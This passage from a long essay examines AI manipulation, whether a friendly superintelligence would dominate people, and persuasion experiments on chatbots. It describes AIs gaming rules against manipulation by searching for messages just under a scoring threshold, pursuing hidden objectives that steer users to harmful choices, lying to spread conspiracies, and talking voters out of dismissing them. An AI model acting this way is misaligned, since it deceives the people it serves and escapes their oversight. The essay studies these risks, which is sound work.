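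A commenter objected that people often do become absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed but said they usually notice later and learn from it. Another commenter argued that Wentworth's question remains even if a mind has no separate parts. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string around a finger as a reminder, but will not consider vomiting so that they are hungry enough to go shopping later. People seem willing to influence their future selves in some ways and not in others, and a good explanation of the difference might also apply to how an AI should influence people.

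Another suggestion in the discussion is that capable reasoners would learn to resist crude tricks but stay open to evidence and argument, because shutting these out would make them worse at reasoning. Legitimate influence might then be whatever a good reasoner would choose to stay open to. This idea is promising for designing AIs that deal with each other, but humans can't remove their weaknesses as easily, so an AI would have to judge which ones they would remove if they could.

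Even if Wentworth is right about the parts of a mind, the same rule may not protect people. A module has a definite goal, so it is clear what other modules must not overwrite. Byrnes makes a similar point in reply to Jacob Cannell, whom he reads as suggesting that an AI could learn what manipulation is by learning to avoid being manipulated. An AI with the goal of making paperclips will resist any change to that goal because the change would mean fewer paperclips. Humans are still working out what they want, and part of what they object to in manipulation is interference with that process. Armstrong's valet could not use a rule that protected only settled goals to decide how to teach the billionaire about charities.

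### Whether clear cases are enough

One commenter thought the discussion had become too pessimistic, since some cases are clear, such as consensual therapy or coaching. Another replied that quite a few people consent to coaching and later feel that the coach manipulated them, even excluding groups that most people would call cults. When these people consented, they were predicting that they would be glad of the changes, not accepting in advance whatever the coach might do.

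The first commenter is right that a concept can be useful without a sharp boundary. Threats, lies about a button and subliminal messages, if they worked, would be wrong on almost any account, and an AI that avoided only these would be much safer than one that avoided nothing. But an AI with a goal of its own would have a reason to look for influence that is not clearly manipulative. Suppose its designers gave each message one point for each of Cohen's features it fully had and a fraction of a point for each it partly had, and prohibited messages that scored above three. The AI could search through millions of messages for the most persuasive one that scored 2.9. A human salesman might try the same thing, but could consider far fewer messages.

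### What the view would mean for self-governance

If Ackerman and Cohen are right, designers cannot give an AI an exact rule against manipulation, but they can still forbid particular features of it, such as lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar advice from Anne Barnhill, who thinks that agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying what seems wrong with a particular influence and asking whether it really is a problem. This approach would deal with many cases one at a time, but it would help less with the adviser who has ten true considerations and whose only suspicious act is choosing which of them to mention. Designers would have to rely on someone's judgement in the remaining cases.

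If Byrnes is right, the problem extends beyond manipulation, because he applies the same argument to empowerment, agency, helpfulness, corrigibility and responsibility. Autonomy may belong on his list too, since the "own" in "one's own decisions" may depend on the same mistaken picture. An AI that stopped believing in that picture might then stop valuing autonomy. Byrnes asks why he should want an AI to avoid manipulation if the idea is confused, though he expects an answer that leaves ordinary values mostly intact. The outward part of self-governance is more secure, because even an AI that could predict every vote could tell whether a parliament had met and whether officials had counted the ballots correctly.

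A definition would refute Byrnes if it fitted the clear cases and an AI could not get around it, however well the AI understood people. Researchers could also test his argument without a definition, because it implies that AIs' concept of manipulation should restrain them less as they become better at predicting people. He would probably be wrong about this if researchers could find that concept inside successive models and it kept guiding their behaviour in situations unlike their training, even if nobody could put the concept into words. Wentworth's guess would gain support if groups of AI agents, trained separately on different tasks, developed similar rules about how they may influence each other. Refuting Ackerman and Cohen would require finding a feature that all manipulation has and that nothing else does. Noggle's candidate, a mistake by the person influenced, would first have to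 fit the case of the parent who buys a phone to get a quiet house.

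## The objection that freedom granted by a master is not self-government

Suppose researchers found a definition of manipulation that no AI could get around, and built a superintelligence that never manipulated or coerced anyone. People would run their own affairs, but only for as long as the AI allowed it. Some philosophers would deny that this is self-government, because the AI would still have power over people however well it behaved.

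### The kindly slave-owner

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to develop this idea, which he traces to the Roman republic. In an interview with Persuasion, he describes the Romans' image of a slave with a kind master. Such a master might let the slave trade, travel and speak as he likes, and refuse him nothing for forty years. Pettit says the slave would never have been free in that time, because he needed his master's permission for everything, even though he always got it. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, the slave would have been free throughout.

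Pettit calls this domination. In 1997 he gave it three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other
2. it can do so arbitrarily
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit says people interfere with a choice if they remove an option, replace it with another (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Misrepresenting an option includes manipulating how someone understands it. So an AI that could manipulate voters would meet the first condition even if it never manipulated them.

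Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean unchecked, not capricious or unjust. An employer who can fire people for their politics has arbitrary power over what they say, even if she has never fired anyone. Pettit cares most about basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. He wants people to have enough protection, though not necessarily perfect, to look each other in the eye, with no good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

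Interference without domination is also possible. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, recounts Pettit's example of a drinker who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes him promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. If the drinker asks for the key that same night and the friend refuses, the friend is following the drinker's own instructions. If the friend instead kept the key out of concern for the drinker's health, he would be dominating the drinker.

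### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that computers might keep people as pets if people were lucky. In a reply published in the same journal, *AI & Society*, Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates Sparrow's argument in premises, which come roughly to this:

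1. People should want to be free.
2. If they want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could do so, even if it never did.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI would act only in people's interests, and answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and then do what they asked. Sparrow grants that this has some merit, but says that a government must also be "hostage to reason". If its reasons don't convince the citizens, they must be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. He assumes, as most writers on superintelligence do, that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

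He also expects people to pander to the AI, as dogs and cats work to please their owners. This is less convincing, because people would have little reason to flatter an AI that they knew would ignore flattery. But they would still have no recourse if the AI changed.

### Luck's reply

Luck compares the AI with God, understood as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Each of Sparrow's reasons for thinking that a friendly AI would dominate people also seems to apply to God. So anyone Sparrow convinces should also hope that God doesn't exist. Luck suggests that those who hope God does exist could reject the premise that people should want to be free, if that means as free as possible. People should instead want "optimal" freedom, which allows a good agent to overrule them for the right reasons.

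Luck supports this with two imaginary futures. In both, technology corrupts humanity, which decides to attack any alien civilization that might threaten its luxury. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops the attack. He thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates people. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent to care for them properly.

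The example of the aliens is a good reason not to want an AI that lets humans do anything at all. But destroying other civilizations doesn't affect only humans, so an AI could prevent it and still leave humans to govern themselves. The comparison with parents is weaker. Children normally outgrow their parents' control, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence, and Luck himself warns that what is permissible towards children may not be permissible towards adults. His AI would also have to know which reasons for overruling people are right, and valuing self-governance was supposed to make that unnecessary.

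Luck claims that the loss of freedom under a friendly superintelligence might not be bad, but he doesn't claim that people would be fully free. He isn't confident that such an AI would be the kind of agent that can dominate anyone.

### An AI that could not want to interfere

Perhaps the AI's power would not be arbitrary if its values reliably forbade it to interfere. Pettit denies that moral conviction is enough, because a person can act against a conviction or lose it. But Simpson notes that Pettit accepts one kind of internal check, one that disables the person, such as a phobia. For example, a guard who is terrified of heights has no power to chase anyone across a roof.

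So the answer depends on how the AI's restraint works. An AI that weighs taking over against its respect for self-governance and decides not to resembles the kindly master, while one that could never choose to take over resembles the guard. Sparrow agrees that an AI that could not act against humanity's interests would leave people free. But he doubts that a system with such fixed limits would be a real agent, or that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. He also fears that these limits would make a mistaken idea of people's interests permanent.

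Luck has a good answer to the doubt about agency, which is that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. Sparrow's other worries are harder to answer. Another problem is that if the guard's employer can cure his phobia at any time, the person on the roof is at the employer's mercy. Similarly, a company that could rewrite the AI's values would be the master.

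According to Goldwater, two other philosophers, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, treat a person's unfreedom as a matter of how likely others are to interfere with them. Suppose a slave-owner has a 1% chance of turning cruel each year, and an AI has a 0.001% chance. Over 50 years, the slave has about a 40% chance of suffering cruelty, while people under the AI have a 0.05% chance. On the probability view, those people are almost completely free. Pettit replies that being in another's power is a separate ground for concern, which remains even if the probability of interference is tiny.

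Pettit seems right that a slave does not become free just because his master is very unlikely to interfere with him. Someone might still reasonably prefer a 0.05% risk to the risks of an ordinary human government, but it is hard to know that the risk is 0.05%. A slave whose master had been kind for forty years would also have estimated a low risk, and he would have had no protection if he was wrong.

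### Whether people could take the power back

Democracies already delegate decisions to bodies that voters don't directly choose, such as central banks and constitutional courts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that this works because the public or its legislature can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and take back their powers. People delegating to a superintelligence would understand it far less well than it understood them.

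According to the paper, fiduciary theory leaves the most room for AI authority. This theory treats a government as something like a trustee. People need not have chosen the trustee, but it must act in their interest and the arrangement must be revocable. The paper adds that human institutions must have the authority to end an AI's role and be able to use it with the abilities they already have.

A corrigible AI seems to meet these requirements, since it lets people switch it off. But if the switch works only because the AI chooses not to block it, people have this power only with the AI's permission. Pettit sees the same problem with governments, as Simpson explains. If voters had influence only because their rulers allowed it, the rulers would still dominate them. So citizens must also be ready to resist through protest, civil disobedience and, in extreme cases, revolution.

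People must also be able to bear the consequences of using the switch. If an AI had run a country's electricity grid for twenty years, parliament might have the legal right to dismiss it but be unable to find anyone who could run the grid in its place.

If people did keep a working switch, they would have unchecked power over the AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that a veto humans can use at any time and for any reason is a textbook case of arbitrary power. If AIs were the kind of beings that non-domination protects, the argument against a superintelligent master would also apply to human control of AI. The paper leaves open whether AIs are such beings.

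### Neighbours and strong states

Critics say Pettit's standard condemns far more than superintelligence. A state strong enough to protect citizens from each other could also oppress them. Pettit answers that citizens can share control of the state equally and resist it if it stops responding to them. Simpson objects that a people strong enough to resist the state could also crush any individual.

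Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. If one wants to attack and the others refuse, the slave depends on those who refuse. If all three are kind, he is safer, but only their kindness protects him. Simpson compares him with a Dalit, a member of a group once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well. The neighbours have sincerely given up caste prejudice, and the man no longer thinks about danger. But they could still attack him together, and for Pettit their sincerity should not count. Simpson concludes that nobody who lives among other people can be free in Pettit's sense.

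In reply to a similar argument by Niko Kolodny, Pettit distinguishes an existing agent that can interfere with you from the mere possibility of separate people combining into one. On his view, hostile racists in a café dominate a customer if each knows that the others would back him up, but not if they are unaware of their joint power. This is plausible for strangers who have never thought of acting together, but less so for villagers who know that they could. A superintelligence, however, would already be a single agent and would presumably know its own power, so Pettit's reply would not apply to it.

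Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint is about being inferior to another person, though he accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable. On his account, only natural persons can rank above others in the relevant way. An AI might therefore rule people without making them its inferiors, but the people who controlled the AI could still make everyone else their inferiors.

Simpson's conclusion may help the case for the friendly AI more than Pettit's would. He thinks freedom has to rest partly on civic virtue, and if people can be free while relying on their neighbours' good character, perhaps they can also be free while relying on an AI's. But relying on many neighbours is safer than relying on one master. Suppose each of Simpson's three masters independently has a 1% chance of turning hostile in a given year. The chance that at least two do is about 0.03%, compared with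 1% for a single master who could act alone. A million copies of one AI would not give the same protection, because they would share the same values and probably turn hostile together.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to superintelligent AI. Madison Mills reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Proponents compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use once evidence shows they are safer than human drivers. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said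 that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

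Amodei answered Axios the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern society, but distinguishes this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI, including having it build its successors without adequate human supervision. He accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

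On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

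Amodei's distinction is useful because a passenger can get out of a self-driving car and take a bus. But an AI that did enough separate tasks could gain power over a whole society without anyone asking it to govern. OpenAI's proposal comes closer to answering Sparrow because it would limit the AI's power as well as its motives, though it will have little effect until somebody sets and enforces the limits. Wang states a goal without explaining how to reach it.

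Commentators outside the companies differ on how much the leaders disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that Amodei's reply is consistent with his earlier public statements and that the Axios framing is uncharitable. But he also thinks no company has a workable alternative to handing over control, except not building superintelligence. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

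Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, says many people in the industry expect a handover to AI because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An employee of a large AI company told Ruxandra Teslo that he did not prefer rule by AI but saw no other option once superintelligence existed (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). If companies bring about a handover because each believes nobody can stop it, humanity will have lost its self-governance without deciding to give it up.

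### What people would need besides a restrained AI

Suppose a town lets an AI run its water supply and votes every four years on whether to keep it. The vote gives the town control only if somebody can switch the AI off even when it objects. The town also needs people who can still run the pumps, and a way to judge the AI's performance without relying on the AI or its copies. If the company that trained the AI can change the AI's values without the town's agreement, the town must be able to check the company too.

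The town would still need protection from manipulation, because an AI that could talk voters out of every attempt to dismiss it would keep its position even if every vote were counted properly.

If an AI were far more capable than all of humanity, people might be unable to secure any of this against its will. They would then have to choose between not building it and accepting some domination. Even those who accepted domination would have good reason to want the AI to value human self-governance. A kind master is better than a cruel one, and a slave-owner who truly valued his slave's freedom would free him. An AI that valued humanity's freedom in the same way would help people build checks on its power while they still needed its help, and would give up that power irreversibly.

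## Whether honest persuasion and manipulation come apart in experiments

An AI that helped people build checks on its power could still manipulate them in the process, and they would need a way to detect it. In the past two years, researchers have enrolled more than 120,000 people in experiments on how chatbots change minds. No experiment can refute a definition of manipulation, since a philosopher can always keep it and describe the result differently. But designers need something they can measure, and the rival views disagree about what that should be.

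### What each view predicts

If influence is manipulative because of how it works on the mind, an AI that uses guilt, fear and false urgency should affect people differently from one that only gives reasons. Hiding these tactics would probably make their effect stronger.

If manipulation lies in the aim, an AI with a hidden goal should lead people astray even when it isn't given a list of tactics, and should stop when researchers remove the goal. If manipulation means moving people away from what they would have wanted, the effects of honest persuasion should last better than those of manipulation as people get more information and time. If manipulation has no precise definition, these measures should often give conflicting results.

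### Many facts, some of them false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or supplying facts and evidence.

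Facts moved opinion most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Recasting an argument in moral terms moved opinion less than that plain instruction did. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

This is good news for rational persuasion only if the facts are true. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They also estimated that an AI built for maximum persuasion would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. A listener would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about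 one. The number of accurate claims would also more than triple.

The false claims may have been a by-product of trying to say so much. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Lying made much more difference in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less able to promote it.

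The two results are compatible. On most political issues, each side has enough true considerations to fill a conversation, but someone defending a false conspiracy theory soon runs out of them. Requiring accuracy therefore protects people well when the truth is mostly on one side, but less well on questions about what a society should value, which are a large part of what a self-governing people has to decide.

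### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a human. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI moved opinion about 13 points more, random members of the public 4.7, professional canvassers 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

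Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it. That is about half the success rate of the imaginary AI that campaigned for the dam, but higher than the human persuaders' 24% to 34%.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. This raised their effect to 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

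In a final experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it said, which no one lists as a manipulative tactic. But people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may also leave people less opportunity to evaluate claims and argue back. If an AI deliberately used volume to do this, Gorin or Hanna could call it manipulative, because it would be making people weigh their reasons badly. On the pressure account, it would not be manipulative, since anyone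 could stop reading.

People may also resist persuasion less simply because they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw little point in arguing with an AI because they thought its opinion was fixed. The AI had the same instructions in both groups, so a definition of manipulation based only on the speaker's technique would not capture this difference.

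### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment in which hidden influence should have worked well if it were especially powerful. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

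The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how much people's views normally vary. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert arguments may have had no effect. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's initial views would narrow it. Even at the top of that margin, the effect of the covert arguments would be only a third of the effect of the open ones.

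However, the two treatments differed in more than secrecy. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the user to bring it up, so someone who mostly wanted recipes would have heard very little of the argument. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what a chatbot can do covertly in ordinary use, but not about whether an argument is less persuasive when its purpose is hidden. To test that, researchers would have to give both groups the same number of arguments.

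A 1-point shift could still matter in an election as close as the Mississippi Senate race, if it went mostly in one direction. But the experiment measured opinions about economic policy, not votes. The chatbot also argued against each person's existing view, so its effects would largely have cancelled out across an electorate.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants were warned that it was politically biased. This supports Susser and colleagues' claim that people can make allowances for influence they know about. But here, making allowances helped people hold on to a mistaken belief, so disclosure does not always help people respond to reasons.

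### More manipulative tactics, often no more influence

The most direct test of tactics is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards favouring one option, and the rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote one option. For half of these people, the instructions also required the model to use manipulative tactics, and for the other half they barred it from deceiving anyone or making up information.

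Another AI then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not.

More than three times as many manipulative replies made no significant difference to what people believed or did about public policy. Both versions of the AI had more effect than the cards on three of the four measures, but neither beat the other. Elsewhere the results were mixed:

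- On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a view that people already leaned towards. It was no better at reversing their view or getting them to stake a small bonus on it.
- On supplements, the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and an AI may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

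So the number of manipulative tactics in an AI's replies is a poor guide to how much it will influence people. This is compatible with defining manipulation by the means used, because a failed guilt trip still counts as manipulation under that definition. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harm to the person's reasoning whether or not it works. But if designers removed the eight tactics, an AI might still influence opinions almost as much.

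This evidence has two gaps. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where the outcomes didn't differ, so we don't know how the counts compared in the conversations where the outcomes did differ. Both versions of the AI also had a hidden goal, so the comparison shows the effect of adding extra tactics but not the effect of the hidden goal itself.

### A hidden objective with and without psychological tactics

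Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, did include an AI with no hidden goal. Their 233 participants imagined having to make a purchase or deal with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

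One version tried to help the user. A second had a secret objective that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation strategies, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| Version of the AI | Shifts to a harmful option, emotional problems | Shifts to a harmful option, purchases |
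|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 12.8% | 28.3% |
| Hidden objective | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| Hidden objective and list of strategies | 41.5% | 59.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, including 35.8% for the helpful version, but the pattern is the same. The hidden objective greatly increased harmful choices, and adding the list of strategies did not increase them further. The list did have some effect on how highly people rated the purchase options.

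Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm, which fits the aim-based view well. But the list of strategies may have been redundant, because the second version was also told to influence people covertly, was given the participant's personality traits, and had to consider their vulnerabilities before each reply. An AI that reasons about someone's weaknesses will probably find many of the strategies by itself. The experiment shows that designers cannot prevent manipulation by withholding such a list, but it doesn't show that aims do harm without manipulative means.

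*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison. Models instructed to argue for a side moved people's political opinions. When the same models simply provided information, they did not detectably move opinions toward their own measurable political leanings. This is reassuring about biases that nobody has told a model to act on. But an instruction to argue changes both what a model says and its aim, so this experiment cannot separate their effects either.

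### Judging influence by its results

The results of influence are easier to measure than its aims, but they depend on when and how researchers measure them. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in their opinion studies again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

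Whether influence lasts is a poor test of it, because people forget good arguments too, and successful brainwashing would last very well. By that test, nearly all of this persuasion might seem superficial. A more useful test is whether a correction can reverse the change in opinion. In the study by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy belief, which suggests that participants could still respond to reasons and had lacked only the right ones.

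An AI could also look strong in a study that measures opinions and weak in one that measures actions, or the reverse. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour, but conversations packed with information, which change opinions well, were less effective at getting people to act.

The baseline matters here as much as it did in the formulas that compare an AI with the null policy. In Google DeepMind's study of supplements, people who talked with the less manipulative AI were less likely to strengthen their initial preference than people who read the cards. But the cards were one-sided too, and they were unusually effective in that study, perhaps because they looked like customer reviews, so this comparison doesn't show that the AI made people more open-minded. The AI might have seemed much more influential if the people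 who talked with it had been compared with people who had read nothing.

Together, the experiments fit Cohen's idea of a cluster better than they fit any single test of manipulation. Secrecy, manipulative tactics, false claims, hidden goals and strong effects do not reliably occur together. An AI can openly argue for a position and still mislead people with false facts, or argue in secret for two months and barely change their minds. An exact definition may still exist, perhaps based on a feature that none of these researchers measured. But designers who check for one of these features cannot assume they have dealt with the others.

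### What the experiments leave open about superintelligence

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, divides persuasive ability into levels, from the median human through the best humans to "genuinely superhuman persuasion". Linch thinks it is surprisingly hard to know where today's AIs stand. Beating a debater in a ten-minute text chat is only one kind of persuasion. Others include building relationships, holding people's attention and inventing ideologies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AIs' success in studies has not carried over to the outside world.

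Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power makes it about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a model trained with a thousand times as much would gain about 4.8 points, which would not make it irresistible. But the estimate comes from models that persuade mostly by saying a lot. An AI that understood people far better might need only one remark, chosen by predicting what the listener would do after hearing it. Personal information has added little to persuasion so far, but these experiments can't establish whether that is because people are hard to predict or because current models are bad at predicting them.

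The methods might stop working too. An AI that searches conversations for eight familiar tactics will miss a tactic that no human has thought of. Ethics rules prevent researchers from doing real harm to participants, so the experiments use small bonuses, fictional supplements and imaginary quarrels. Every one of these studies also depends on comparing people who received some influence with people who did not. If a whole society relied on the same superintelligence for years, there would be no comparison group.

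### A better experiment

Researchers could learn more from current systems by separately varying the AI's goal, its tactics and whether it discloses them. Suppose people had to choose between two pension plans, and an actuary had already worked out which was better for each of them. The AI's goal would be to promote plan A to some people, to promote plan B to others, and just to help the rest choose. Within each group, the AI could use any tactics in half the conversations. In the other half, it could make only accurate claims and could not use any tactics from a list like Google DeepMind's. In half the conversations of each type, the AI would begin by stating its goal and how it meant to persuade. All the conversations would contain the same number of claims, so that volume could not explain the results.

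The most informative measure would be the difference in the share of people choosing A between those whose AI promoted A and those whose AI promoted B. If 70% of the first group chose A but only 30% of the second did, the gap would be 40 percentage points, and the AI's assigned side would have greatly affected people's choices. If both groups mostly chose the better plan, the gap would be close to zero.

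| What happens to the gap | View it would support |
|---|---|
| It closes when the AI may not use manipulative tactics | Manipulation lies in the means |
| It closes when the AI reveals its goal and methods | Manipulation is hidden influence |
| It stays open under both rules, although an AI with no side leads most people to the better plan | Manipulation lies in the aim |
| It closes a week later, when everyone sees all the relevant considerations | Manipulation is a departure from what people would conclude with better information |
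| It follows a different pattern for each subject | Manipulation has no single measurable feature |

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) suggests a more thorough way to handle disclosure: an interface that shows users an AI's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The whole experiment also looks feasible, since researchers would need to assign about 12,500 people to an AI that promoted one of the plans to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point reduction in the gap from a ban on tactics. That is far fewer people than took part in the largest study so far.

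The researchers should then repeat the experiment with a question of value, such as how a town should divide its budget between a library and a park. The better answer to such a question can't be calculated in advance. If the gap remained even after everyone had seen all the considerations, the researchers would know that the AI had changed what people wanted, but they would still have to decide whether it had manipulated them.

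## Whether human judgment can stand in for a definition

People often conclude that somebody has manipulated them without having a definition of manipulation. An AI could learn to predict these judgments, avoid what people would object to, and ask about doubtful cases. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes expects people who work on language models to consider this the obvious solution. He sees it as giving up on an exact definition and relying directly on human judgment, real or simulated.

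One version of the idea is an approval-directed agent, an AI that acts only in ways its supervisor would approve of. If it bothers the supervisor by accident, it treats that as a mistake to avoid next time. Nobody has to define manipulation, because the AI learns the supervisor's sense of it from examples.

### The case for asking people

Seth Herd, replying to Byrnes, agrees that no sharp line separates manipulation from help, but thinks humans can make the judgment calls well enough. Herd thinks they could get a future they like a great deal, both when they look forward to it and by the standards they end up with, even if it isn't the one they most want.

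Herd prefers an AI that follows instructions. Its user would tell it not to do anything the user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases for the user to decide. Another commenter tests this with an AI that wants a future full of pink ponies. Herd says the AI would have to admit that it likes ponies and plans to keep describing possible futures in ways that emphasise how wonderful ponies are. The user could accept this or tell it to stop. If the user accepts and comes to want ponies, Herd concludes that a future with ponies was one of the many the user would have been happy with. He says the same about hedonium.

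Unlike a single definition, this approach lets people set different limits. Someone who dislikes emotional appeals can forbid them, while someone else can welcome them. It works less well for a town that shares one AI, because the voters would have to agree on the limits or let a majority set them. The AI also has to recognise doubtful cases and describe them fairly, and the user's answer may depend on the description.

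### An AI that searches for what the judge misses

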